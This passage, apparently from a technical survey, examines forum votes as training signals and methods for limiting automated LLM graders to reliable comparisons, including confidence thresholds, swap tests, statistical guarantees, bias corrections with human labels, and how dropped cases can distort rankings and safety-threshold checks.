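The collected replies included both winners and losers, so the method measures how typical a reply is. Because typical replies win so often, any reward model trained on votes could get a good part of its accuracy by recognising what a normal answer looks like in each forum. It would then undervalue an answer that is unusual and better. The check relies on the same scores as SHP, so it can't show whether typical replies are more helpful.

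Gerard and Volkova then used the method to train chatbots for communities without preference labels, including support groups for people with eating disorders and Russian-language pages documenting a conflict. Language models acting as judges preferred these chatbots to ones trained by ordinary fine-tuning on the community's text in 53.8% to 57.6% of comparisons. The figure for the eating disorder group on Reddit is 53.8% in the paper's table but 58.8% in its text. The chatbots were judged on relevance and authenticity, so a chatbot did well if it sounded like a member of the group.

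Sounding like a member is a poor goal if the group's habits are harmful, as they may well be in an eating disorder forum. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that their method reproduces harmful norms and misinformation, and that it doesn't account for people who only read or who have left. They describe acceptance as a record of how a community behaves, not of what its members endorse. Acceptance is an even narrower target than community approval, because members wouldn't necessarily vote for a typical reply.

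### Votes as a first stage of training

The evidence is strongest that vote-trained models predict what a particular community approves of. There is also good evidence that they predict correctness on Stack Exchange when the model is large and has learned the subject. The evidence is weakest that they predict what outside raters find helpful. Their agreement with those raters ranges from slightly above chance in LitBench's study to about 63% on Chatbot Arena.

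Developers can improve on this by training on votes first and then on careful comparisons, as Askell and colleagues proposed in 2021. Wang and colleagues tested this with *WorldPM* and comparison datasets of different sizes. The table shows the style-adjusted accuracy of their 72-billion-parameter model with and without the training on votes.

| Careful comparisons | Mathematics, without votes | Mathematics, with votes | Chatbot Arena, without votes | Chatbot Arena, with votes |
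|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 7,000 | 69.9% | 77.2% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| about 100,000 | 72.8% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| about 800,000 | 79.4% | 83.0% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

Votes helped most when careful comparisons were scarce, and they helped more with mathematics than with predicting people's choices. With the first stage, 7,000 comparisons gave better results on both tests than 100,000 did without it. The 800,000 comparisons alone did better than either, and the first stage did not consistently help the largest model on safety tests. A developer with few careful comparisons therefore has good reason to start from Stack Exchange votes, but what the developer collects afterwards still determines whether the model learns to refuse harmful requests or to write answers that people outside the forum prefer.

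## How automated graders can be limited to comparisons they judge reliably

Forum votes and automated graders are both cheap substitutes for careful human comparisons. An automated grader is a language model or reward model that scores or compares outputs in an evaluation, for example to test which of two chatbots gives better answers. Like vote scores, its verdicts are more reliable on some pairs than on others. Selective grading uses the grader only for comparisons it is likely to get right.

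The grader compares two outputs and picks one. The developer computes a reliability signal, a number that should be higher when the verdict is more likely to be right, and accepts the verdict if the signal exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the developer drops the comparison or passes it to a stronger grader or a person. Coverage is the share of comparisons in which the developer accepts the grader's verdict.

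Suppose a grader is right on 800 of 1,000 comparisons, including 570 of the 600 with the highest signal. Accepting only those 600 gives 60% coverage and cuts the error rate from 20% to 5%. The other 400 comparisons contain 170 of the 200 errors, and a person would need about 13 hours to judge all 400 at two minutes each. A higher threshold usually lowers both the error rate and the coverage, but only if the signal is informative. If the signal were unrelated to accuracy, the 600 accepted verdicts would contain about 120 errors.

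*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970 on when a classifier should decline to answer, given how bad an error is compared with a refusal. If a wrong verdict is ten times as bad as asking a person, the grader should decide only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right.

### Signals of reliability

The order in which a grader reads two answers can change its choice, much as position on a page changes votes. A developer can test for this by showing the pair twice, in opposite orders, and accepting the verdict only if the same answer wins both times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports results on LLMBar, a test of whether graders recognise which answer follows the instructions. Swapping the order reversed 32% of verdicts by a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 12% to 15% of those by models from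 the company MiniMax. The swap test detects only errors that depend on order, so a grader that always picks the longer answer would still pass.

Another signal is the grader's confidence. The developer can ask for it as a number or read the probability the model gave its verdict. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested several such signals with four language models as graders on three sets of comparisons labelled by people. The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct verdict had a higher signal than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so a useless signal would score 50%.

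| Signal | Range over four graders and three test sets |
|---|---|
| Confidence that the grader states as a number | 45–50% |
| Probability of the verdict in one order | 66–80% |
| Same verdict in both orders | 66–77% |
| Probability averaged over both orders | 69–82% |

Stated confidence was useless here, and *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found it little better with GPT-4 Turbo, at about 55%. Asking the same model five times and counting how often it gave the same answer was no better than chance in five of six tests, although taking the majority answer made the verdicts more accurate. All these graders are from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

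A developer can also have several graders vote and accept only large majorities. This works best if the graders make their errors independently. If the errors of n graders have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent graders. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten graders, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the accurate frontier models they tested, even those from different companies. Repeated votes by one model add much less. For juries made up of copies of a single Qwen3 model, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. At 0.95, five votes are worth 1.04.

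Unanimity is also more reliable in some subjects than in others. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families answered questions instead of grading. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, because they made the same mistakes more often there.

The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers can serve as a signal of its confidence, since the Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap into a probability that one answer is preferred to the other. That probability can be badly wrong on answers unlike those in the training data. Readers only slightly preferred the machine-written stories that Fein and colleagues' reward model ranked highest over those it ranked lowest.

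Developers can also limit a grader to types of task on which it has been accurate. In Badshah and colleagues' tests, a Qwen grader with 14 billion parameters chose the right answer in 87.4% of pairs from RewardBench but only 60.4% from JudgeBench, which has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A developer could use this grader for tasks like those in RewardBench and ask people to judge tasks like those in JudgeBench. But a grader with high average accuracy on a type of task can still fail on the hard cases within it, and its accuracy may fall when newer chatbots make subtler mistakes.

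### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A grader that reports 90% confidence may be right only 75% of the time, so a 90% confidence threshold doesn't ensure 90% accuracy. Jung and colleagues therefore set the threshold using comparisons that people have already labelled.

Simulated Annotators is a method for better estimating a grader's confidence in a comparison. The grader sees a few comparisons with one person's choices, then predicts that person's choice on a new pair. The method repeats this with examples from other people, typically five sets of five examples, and averages the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins, and that average is the confidence, which is low when the simulated people disagree.

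For GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, this reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its agreement with people from 21.7 to 9.5 percentage points. Simulating real people explains only a small part of the improvement, because examples with random labels already reduced the gap to 11.3 points.

Jung and colleagues set the threshold using about 500 labelled pairs. They start with a very high threshold and count how often the accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels. Because a low count could be due to chance, they compute an upper bound, which is the highest true error rate that would produce so few disagreements with a probability of at least δ. They then lower the threshold step by step as long as the bound stays at or below the target error rate α.

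If α and δ are both 10% and a threshold accepts 100 labelled pairs, five disagreements are acceptable because the upper bound is 9.1%, but a sixth raises it to 10.3%, which is too high. Even with no disagreements, the threshold must accept at least 22 pairs to bring the bound below 10%.

The method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that accepted verdicts on new pairs will agree with people at a rate of at least 1 − α. The δ allows for an unlucky draw of labelled pairs. The agreement rate is an average over all accepted verdicts, so the error rate may be much higher for one kind of pair. The proof also assumes that the new pairs come from the same source as the labelled ones, and the guarantee sets no minimum for coverage.

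Agreement with people is also a weaker standard than correctness, and in two of the three test sets, each human label was one person's choice.

When one grader isn't confident enough, the method passes the pair to a stronger grader with its own threshold. Jung and colleagues used Mistral 7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4 Turbo, and divided δ by three so that the guarantee holds for the whole chain. If no grader is confident enough, the pair stays undecided. For factual questions, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a web search before an uncertain grader decides or abstains.

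The table shows the results over 1,000 random divisions of each dataset into labelled and new pairs.

| Test set | Target agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target | Share of verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% |
| ChatArena (chatbot answers) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% |
| Auto-J (chatbot answers) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% |

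When GPT-4 Turbo judged every pair, it agreed with people on about 78% of ChatArena pairs and 63% of Auto-J pairs. Setting its threshold from an upper bound on the disagreement rate only slightly lowers coverage, the share of pairs it judges. Using the raw disagreement rate instead gave 57.7% coverage on the summaries but met the agreement target in fewer than half of the runs.

Coverage falls quickly as the agreement target rises. In another ChatArena test, the labelled pairs and the new pairs came from different chatbots. Coverage was 91% at a target of 75% agreement, 72% at 80%, 55% at 85% and 32% at 90%. Despite the change of chatbots, the method still met each target in more than 90% of runs.

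People also disagreed more about the pairs that the graders left undecided, so some of those pairs had no clear answer for people either. In a sample of ChatArena pairs with three to five human judgments each, an average of 81.5% of people agreed with the majority on undecided pairs, compared with 90.2% on decided ones.

### Higher coverage from a single grader

Badshah and colleagues obtained the strongest 2026 result for comparisons of two answers. Their grader sees each pair in both orders, and they average the two probabilities that answer A is better. If the probability is 0.95 when A comes first and 0.35 when it comes second, the average p is 0.65. If the two values are 0.90 and 0.80, p is 0.85. They measure uncertainty as

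−[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)],

which is 0.65 in the first case and 0.42 in the second. The maximum is 0.69, when p is 0.5. A verdict counts only if its uncertainty is below a threshold.

Under this rule, the threshold is the highest one at which the number of disagreements among accepted labelled pairs is no more than α, the target error rate, times the number of accepted pairs, minus 1. With a 10% target and 100 accepted pairs, this allows nine disagreements, while the upper bound in the earlier example allowed five. The rule is looser because it keeps the error rate at or below 10% only on average over the sets of labelled pairs a developer might draw, so a developer with one such set may still end up above 10%.

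The table shows coverage at a 10% target. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena contain general conversations with chatbots.

| Grader | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% | 11.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% | not tested |

Accepted verdicts had an average error rate of just under 10% on the first three sets and 5% to 6% on JudgeBench. When the Llama grader judged every pair, it was wrong on 13% to 25% of them, depending on the set. The method therefore makes a fairly good grader more reliable, but it accepts almost no verdicts from a grader that is weak on the task.

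Badshah and colleagues also report that on MT-Bench, with the Llama grader, their method covered 54% of pairs and Jung and colleagues' method covered 17%. The comparison favours the newer method because they ran the older one with a single grader instead of the chain, and with a confidence signal that had only three possible values, whereas Jung and colleagues average probabilities. The older method also has to meet a stricter guarantee.

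Fifty labelled pairs were enough to keep the average error rate below 10%, and 200 gave most of the possible coverage. But the labels must be accurate. Reversing 10% of them at random cut the Llama grader's coverage on MT-Bench from 55% to 2%, so close vote pairs would be a poor source of labels for setting a threshold.

A threshold set on easy comparisons can also fail on harder ones. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen grader with its threshold set on RewardBench accepted 98% of Chatbot Arena pairs and was wrong on 20% of those, twice the target error rate. Jung and colleagues' test was milder because it changed the chatbots but not the source of the conversations.

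Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that when a grader had to choose the best of up to 20 answers, higher confidence no longer reliably meant closer agreement with people, partly because the grader had to divide its probability among so many answers. Their method first reduces the list to a few answers that probably include the one people prefer. The grader then picks one only if its lead over the others is large enough. If the shortlist includes the preferred answer 90% of the time, and accepted picks from shortlists that include it are right 90% of the time, the guaranteed agreement is 81%.

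### Errors that confidence may not reveal

A confidence threshold can't remove errors that a grader makes with high confidence. Bias toward some feature of the text can cause such errors, because the grader may strongly favor one answer when people see no difference or prefer the other.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models and three language models used as graders for five biases: towards length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each bias, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both versions in each pair were its rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the human label.

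The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. This figure may exclude the language models, because the paper also reports it as the average before the reward models were retrained. Among the reward models, conflict exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness but was about 15% for lists, which people also liked. The language models chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

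These rates would be lower on ordinary comparisons, which don't isolate a weakness. The measure also counts a conflict when a model favours the exaggerated answer and people call the pair a tie. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't measure how confident the models were, and a confidence threshold might have removed some of the errors.

The other signals would have caught few of the reward models' errors. A reward model scores each answer separately, so swapping their order can't change the result, and the model passes the swap test even when it is wrong. The four reward models learned from the same collection of preference data, so agreement among them is weak evidence. In a sample of that data, annotators chose the answer with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had a list. Known accuracy on a type of task would help only if the developer had measured it on pairs that differ in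 the relevant feature.

A developer who knows about the bias can try to correct it directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was the worse one. Average conflict fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because the models improved on vagueness and jargon. But the correction overshot for some features, and conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

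A second grader can repeat the first grader's confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined the most confident errors of decision models, a cheaper type of grader. Language models gave the same wrong answer in 86.5% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the 47.9% expected from their general tendencies.

Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, reports a test at Squoosh, a company that sells automated evaluations of web pages. A panel of Gemini 3 Flash judges predicted from screenshots which of two versions of a page had won a real test with customers. The panel saw each pair in both orders, and its votes were unanimous in 33 of 109 new cases. An earlier run had covered 31 of the same cases and gave the same verdict on every one. Yet only 75.8% of the unanimous verdicts were right, while always choosing the new version of the page would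 have been right in 93.9% of those cases. The panel chose the original page six times and was wrong each time. Thirty-three cases are too few to estimate the panel's accuracy well, but they show that perfectly consistent verdicts can still be unreliable.

Some comparisons have no winner. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes graders that pick a side even when their instructions allow them to report that the evidence conflicts. Their confidence does not indicate that they should have reported a conflict.

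### The parallel with vote pairs

A confidence threshold, like a score margin, keeps comparisons whose order is more likely to be right without identifying what makes the others wrong. It removes many near-random choices between similar answers, but it does not remove systematic errors, such as when a grader gives a vague answer a 99% probability of being better.

The timing rule, by contrast, removes one specific cause of error, the head start, and the swap test does the same for position in the prompt. Both accept a winner only if it wins even when that cause works against it. Neither detects other causes of error, such as a preference for long answers.

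The swap test is stronger than the timing rule because the developer controls the order of the answers, while the timing rule depends on an assumption about exposure. An answer that passes the swap test has won in both positions, so position can't predict the winner among the accepted verdicts, whereas under the timing rule the later comment always wins.

Developers can combine the two kinds of rule, as LitBench did with posting times and a score margin. Badshah and colleagues average over both orders before applying a threshold.

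## Whether evaluation results should rest only on the selected comparisons

A developer who accepts only a grader's most reliable verdicts still has to decide what to do with the other comparisons. Having people judge them takes time, so it is tempting to drop them and report results on the accepted ones alone. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Unreliable verdicts can make the wrong system look better.
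2. Developers can identify the reliable verdicts.
3. The result on the reliable verdicts also holds for the comparisons that the developer drops.

The last premise is the weakest, because a confidence threshold limits how often accepted verdicts are wrong but not how much the dropped comparisons may differ from the kept ones.

The argument for using only the selected comparisons is most persuasive when a bad verdict is worse than none. Badshah and colleagues mention leaderboards on which two closely matched systems swap places because the grader favours one position in the prompt. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that graders' scores for the same text vary between runs. A threshold at least gives the accepted verdicts a known error rate. Dropping the other pairs may also do little harm if their answers are equally good. People would split about evenly on those pairs,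 so if half of all pairs were accepted and a system won 60% of them, it would win about 55% overall and still come first.

### Noisy verdicts and one-sided verdicts

Random errors pull a win rate towards 50% but not past it, as they do with preferences in training data. A noisy grader therefore needs more comparisons but tends to get the order of two systems right. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) supports this by citing Brocai and Becker's work on ranking texts, where disagreement was mostly over pairs of similar quality and so had a limited effect on the ranking. It also cites a comparison of 48 graders by Gera and colleagues, which found that a grader's accuracy on single verdicts can differ from its accuracy in ranking systems.

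An accurate grader can rank systems badly if its errors favour one of them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a grader that is right 90% of the time can still misstate a system's score by up to 10 percentage points in either direction. Knowing only that agreement rate, we can be sure of the order only when systems are more than 20 points apart, and the best systems often differ by only a few points.

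A developer who keeps only the reliable verdicts can still rank two systems wrongly if the remaining errors favour one of them. Suppose system X truly wins 45% of the accepted comparisons, and 10% of the accepted verdicts are wrong, all in X's favour. The grader's verdicts then give X a 55% win rate, which ranks it above the better system even though the verdicts meet a 10% error target.

### Two systems and a thousand prompts

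Suppose systems X and Y each answer 1,000 prompts. X gives the better answer to 60% of the 500 easy prompts and 30% of the 500 hard ones, so it wins 45% overall and Y is the better system. The reported result depends on how the grader performs and what the developer does with the hard prompts:

| Grader and treatment of the prompts | Reported win rate of X |
|---|---|
| Flawless on all 1,000 | 45% |
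| Flawless on the easy half, hard half dropped | 60% |
| Flawless on the easy half, hard half counted as ties | 55% |
| Wrong at random on 25% of all 1,000 | 47.5% |

The selective grader makes no mistakes but still reverses the ranking. The grader that is wrong a quarter of the time keeps the order, because it turns 25% of X's 450 wins into losses and 25% of its 550 losses into wins, which leaves X with an expected 475 wins. With this many prompts, random errors would have only about a 3% chance of putting X ahead.

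In general, if c is the coverage, the error from dropping comparisons is

(1 − c) × (win rate on accepted cases − win rate on dropped cases).

Here the error is 0.5 × 30 points, or 15 points. It disappears only if the grader decides every case or the systems compare in the same way on accepted and dropped cases. At the 63% coverage that Jung and colleagues reached on ChatArena, a 10-point difference between accepted and dropped cases would shift the result by 3.7 points, enough to reorder many leading systems. In discussing Jung and colleagues' method, Dorner and colleagues warn that a grader's abstentions introduce a bias of their own if they are related to how well the evaluated system performs.

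Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue in *JudgeBench* that as language models improve, their answers become more sophisticated and need stronger graders. A new system may be better mainly on difficult tasks that an older grader can't assess, so dropping the uncertain cases could remove most of the evidence that the system is better.

Counting uncertain cases as ties is less drastic than dropping them. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a case as a tie when its grader's choice changes with the order of the answers. But counting a case as a tie still assumes that X would win half the time, while dropping it assumes that X would do as well there as on the accepted cases. In the example, X wins only 30% of the hard prompts, so both assumptions are wrong.

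Dropping training pairs is less risky than dropping test cases. It leaves less data and may skew what a reward model learns, but the developer can still measure the effect by testing the model on a full range of cases. Dropping test cases changes what the test measures, so a 60% win rate on easy prompts doesn't measure performance on all 1,000.

### When keeping every case doesn't help

The grader that reports 47.5% is an optimistic example, because it makes errors equally often on easy and hard prompts. If real errors were spread this evenly, no signal could identify the reliable verdicts and selection would be pointless, so anyone who defends selection has to assume that errors cluster in certain cases.

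Suppose the grader is wrong at random on 5% of easy prompts and 45% of hard ones, which is still 25% on average. It then picks X on 59% of the easy prompts and 48% of the hard ones, or 53.5% overall. X now appears better, although the grader favours neither system. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise warns that uneven grader performance across a test set can bias the result, and offers a version of its correction that allows error rates to vary across the set.

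A grader's preference for one system's style biases the result more directly. If the grader turns 20% of X's losses into wins and makes no other errors, X's reported win rate is 56%. Adding prompts makes that figure more precise but doesn't correct it. If the preference is equally strong on easy prompts, dropping the hard half makes the result worse by raising X's reported win rate to 68%.

Graders can also prefer their own outputs. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* partly avoids this by comparing different ways of retrieving documents for the same model, GPT-5.1, which is also the grader, so any general preference for GPT-5.1's writing applies to both answers. But that design can't compare models from different companies. A panel of graders may not help, since *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* found that different graders tended to disagree with people on the same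 comparisons, and a majority vote of five graders did no better than the best single grader.

A grader that is weaker than the systems it judges can reverse their ranking even if it has no preference for style. Dorner and colleagues prove this for questions with two possible answers, where the grader marks an answer correct if it matches the grader's own. Suppose the grader is right on 800 of 1,000 questions. System A is right on the same 800 and 100 more, while system B is right on the same 800 and 50 more. On the 200 questions that the grader gets wrong, it marks every correct answer as incorrect and every incorrect answer as correct, so A scores 90% and B scores 95%.

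Perfect selection would not rank the two systems correctly here. If the developer accepted only the 800 questions on which the grader is right, both systems would score 100%, because A and B differ only on the other 200.

### Checking the dropped cases

A developer who drops cases should at least report the coverage. In the first example, 50% coverage and a 60% win rate on accepted cases mean that X's overall win rate is between 30%, if it loses every dropped case, and 80%, if it wins them all. A reader can then see that the ranking is unsettled. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of graders that judge answers about both text and images, does this. When it lets graders decline to score an answer, it excludes those cases from the scores and reports their share separately. For two graders, that share was nearly half in one category.

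Separating results by difficulty helps if the grader accepts some cases at every level. Suppose it accepts 450 easy prompts and 50 hard ones. Pooling them gives X a win rate of 57%, but weighting each group by its share of the full test gives the correct 45%. This works only if the 50 accepted hard prompts resemble the other 450 hard prompts. They may not, since the grader probably accepted the easiest of them.

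Having people judge a random sample of the dropped cases avoids that assumption. If people judge 100 of the 500 hard prompts and X wins 30 of them, the 95% margin of error for the hard half is about 9 points. The hard prompts make up half of the test, so the estimate of X's overall win rate is 45%, plus or minus about 4.5 points, which is just precise enough to show that Y is ahead. At two minutes each, the 100 judgments take a little over three hours.

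Selecting comparisons this way saves a lot of human judging. Without the grader, 100 human judgments spread over all the prompts would have a margin of nearly 10 points, and matching the smaller margin would take about 400. But the example assumes that the grader makes no errors on the easy half. If 10% of the accepted verdicts were wrong in the same direction, the overall result could be off by another 5 points, so people should also check a random sample of the accepted cases.

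### Correcting the grader with human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a few human labels with many automated verdicts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for any study that supplements real data with a model's predictions, and showed that its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about how the model works. In an evaluation, people label a random sample of n cases, and the grader judges those and N others. The estimate is

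average grader verdict on the N cases + average of (human label − grader verdict) on the n cases.

The second term measures the grader's bias and removes it. The grader in the earlier example reports 56% for X because it turns some losses into wins. If people label 200 of the 1,000 prompts, their win rate for X will on average be 11 points lower than the grader's on those prompts, so the corrected estimate is 45%. Its margin of error is about 5.5 points, compared with 6.9 for the 200 human labels alone.

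An inaccurate grader can make the basic method less precise than using human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the grader's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1, based on how well they track the human labels. In the example, the best weight is about 0.64, which reduces the margin to 4.8 points.

The human labels used for the correction must come from a random sample of all the cases, because labels from only the accepted comparisons don't measure the grader's bias on the rest. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the correction. A developer who trains a grader on 200 labelled cases and measures its bias on the same 200 will underestimate that bias and report an interval that is too narrow. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for deciding in advance how many human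 labels a study needs.

Another correction uses two error rates. Let q₁ be the probability that a grader accepts a correct answer and q₀ the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. If a share θ of answers is correct, the grader reports a share of

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), so θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the bias with a grader that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. A system with no correct answers would still score 30%, and a reported score of 60% means that only 50% of the answers are correct. The researchers estimate both error rates from human-labelled cases.

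Those error rates can differ between systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one correction for several models can point to the wrong winner with high apparent confidence, and reports such a reversal on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Suppose system A is right 50% of the time and system B 55%. The grader accepts 90% of correct answers from both, but 30% of A's incorrect answers and only 10% of B's. The raw scores are 60% for A and 54% for B. Applying A's error rates to both gives 50% and 40%, so the correction widens A's false lead from 6 points to 10. Developers therefore need human labels for every system they compare.

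Automated comparisons alone can't supply the correction, however many there are. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) models an answer's apparent quality as its real quality plus a bonus for some feature, such as length. If long answers keep winning, they may be better, or the grader may overvalue length, and the verdicts are the same either way. On 48 sets of real verdicts, the paper found that every possible size of the bonus fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Position bias is different because the developer can swap the answers without changing their quality. Among the fifteen graders tested, length bias was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones, so a correction borrowed from one grader may be wrong for another.

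### How many human labels a grader can save

Dorner and colleagues calculated the most that any unbiased correction can save when people label a random sample. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones, using the grader is worth at most multiplying the number of human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²).

The main result is that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the grader agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated system succeeds at its task. The multiplier is then at most 2, even with unlimited automated verdicts, so a developer who would need 1,000 human labels without the grader still needs at least 500 with it.

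The limit exists because failures are rare. Suppose a system fails on 100 of 1,000 questions, and the grader misjudges 100 of the answers. If the grader catches every failure but rejects 100 correct answers, the multiplier is 1.8. If it misses 50 failures and rejects 50 correct answers, the multiplier is 1.25. The grader is right 90% of the time in both cases, so a high agreement rate doesn't show how much labelling the grader will save.

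Dorner and colleagues also tested graders on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench. When graders gave yes-or-no verdicts, the multiplier stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probability for each answer raised the multiplier somewhat, but it remained below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged a stronger model.

The condition behind the limit rarely holds when two similar systems are compared directly, because each wins about half the time and most graders agree with people more often than that. The formula still gives only modest savings. With a win rate of 50% and errors that favour neither system, a grader that is right 75% of the time gives a multiplier of 1.33, and a multiplier above 2 requires a grader that is right more than 85% of the time.

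A grader can save more human labels when judging is much easier than doing the task. If it makes a quarter as many mistakes as the evaluated system, the upper limit is a factor of 8. Choosing which cases people label can also help, as the hard prompts showed. But Dorner and colleagues found that even with separate corrections for different groups of cases, a grader rarely more than doubled the value of human labels for the strongest systems. Their experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer graders are more accurate, but so are the systems they judge, and the limit depends on how accurate the grader is relative to the system.

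### When people disagree

All these corrections assume the human label is correct, but some comparisons have no single right answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which one person may consider several ratings reasonable. Whether a comment is toxic can depend on its cultural context, and whether an answer is helpful can depend on how much detail the reader wants.

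Most evaluations make raters choose one option, which hides whether they also consider another option reasonable. Suppose 30 of 100 raters call a comment toxic and 70 do not. The recorded votes would be the same whether the 70 all think "not toxic" is the only reasonable answer or all think both answers are reasonable and picked the milder one. In the first case, 30 people consider "toxic" a reasonable rating, and in the second, all 100 do.

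Developers can choose the wrong grader when a rating task is ambiguous, because people and language models may resolve the ambiguity differently. In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine language models, Guerdan and colleagues compared the usual way of choosing a grader with one based on all the ratings people considered reasonable. The grader chosen the usual way sometimes performed up to 31% worse.

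Dropping disputed cases removes noise if raters disagree because they misread an answer or clicked the wrong button, but it removes part of the result if they want different things. Suppose people split evenly on 400 of 1,000 comparisons because half prefer short answers, and X wins 60% of the other 600. X's overall win rate is 56%, so dropping the disputed cases exaggerates its lead. If a product's users mostly want short answers, the choice of system may also need to be based on those 400 cases.

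Repeated ratings can help tell the two apart, since a careless error is less likely to recur when the same person rates the item again. In a simulation in an earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), decisions to allow or remove an item based on one rating differed from those based on the whole population of raters in 30% of cases. Adding a clearly defined "maybe" option made one rating per item as useful for choosing a grader as three ratings without it. For comparisons, Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters choose a tie.

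Some of the pairs that graders leave undecided aren't true ties. In Jung and colleagues' ChatArena sample, people agreed on those pairs more often than they would by chance. Developers should therefore collect more human judgments on such pairs before treating them as noise.

### Ranking, measuring a rate and clearing a safety threshold

How much the dropped cases matter depends on what the result is for. If it is used only to rank systems, a bias that affects them all equally does not change their order. Dorner and colleagues show that, given enough data, the order will be right if the bias in each system's score is less than half the smallest gap between systems, or less than 1 point for systems 2 points apart. Selected comparisons may be enough to show that one system is far better than another, especially if it leads at every level of difficulty, but they are a poor way to rank systems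 with similar scores.

An estimate of a rate, such as the share of answers with factual errors, has to be right in absolute terms. A bias that cancels out in a ranking still makes the rate wrong, and so does dropping cases where errors are more common. The developer needs human labels for either a random sample of all cases or separate samples of accepted and dropped cases, with each group weighted by its share of the test.

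When results are checked against a safety threshold, the dropped cases may matter most. Suppose a developer will release a chatbot only if it gives harmful answers to less than 1% of 10,000 test prompts. The grader judges 9,500 of the answers and correctly finds 40 harmful ones, a rate of 0.4%. The other 500 include partial refusals, coded language and technical instructions that the grader can't assess. If 20% of those are harmful, the total rises to 140, or 1.4% of all answers, and the chatbot fails the test.

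The developer could count every undecided case as harmful until someone checks it, which gives an upper limit of 5.4%. For the overall rate to be below 1%, fewer than 60 of the 500 undecided cases (12%) can be harmful. If people check a random 100 of them and find at most six harmful answers, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true share among the 500 is below 12%.

That calculation also requires that almost none of the accepted verdicts miss a harmful answer. A 10% error target, common in tests of selective grading, would allow 950 wrong verdicts among the 9,500, far more than the 100 harmful answers that would fail the chatbot. People therefore have to check many of the answers that the grader confidently calls safe. If they check a random 300 and find none harmful, the true share of harmful answers could still be about 1%, so that sample would be too small to clear the chatbot.
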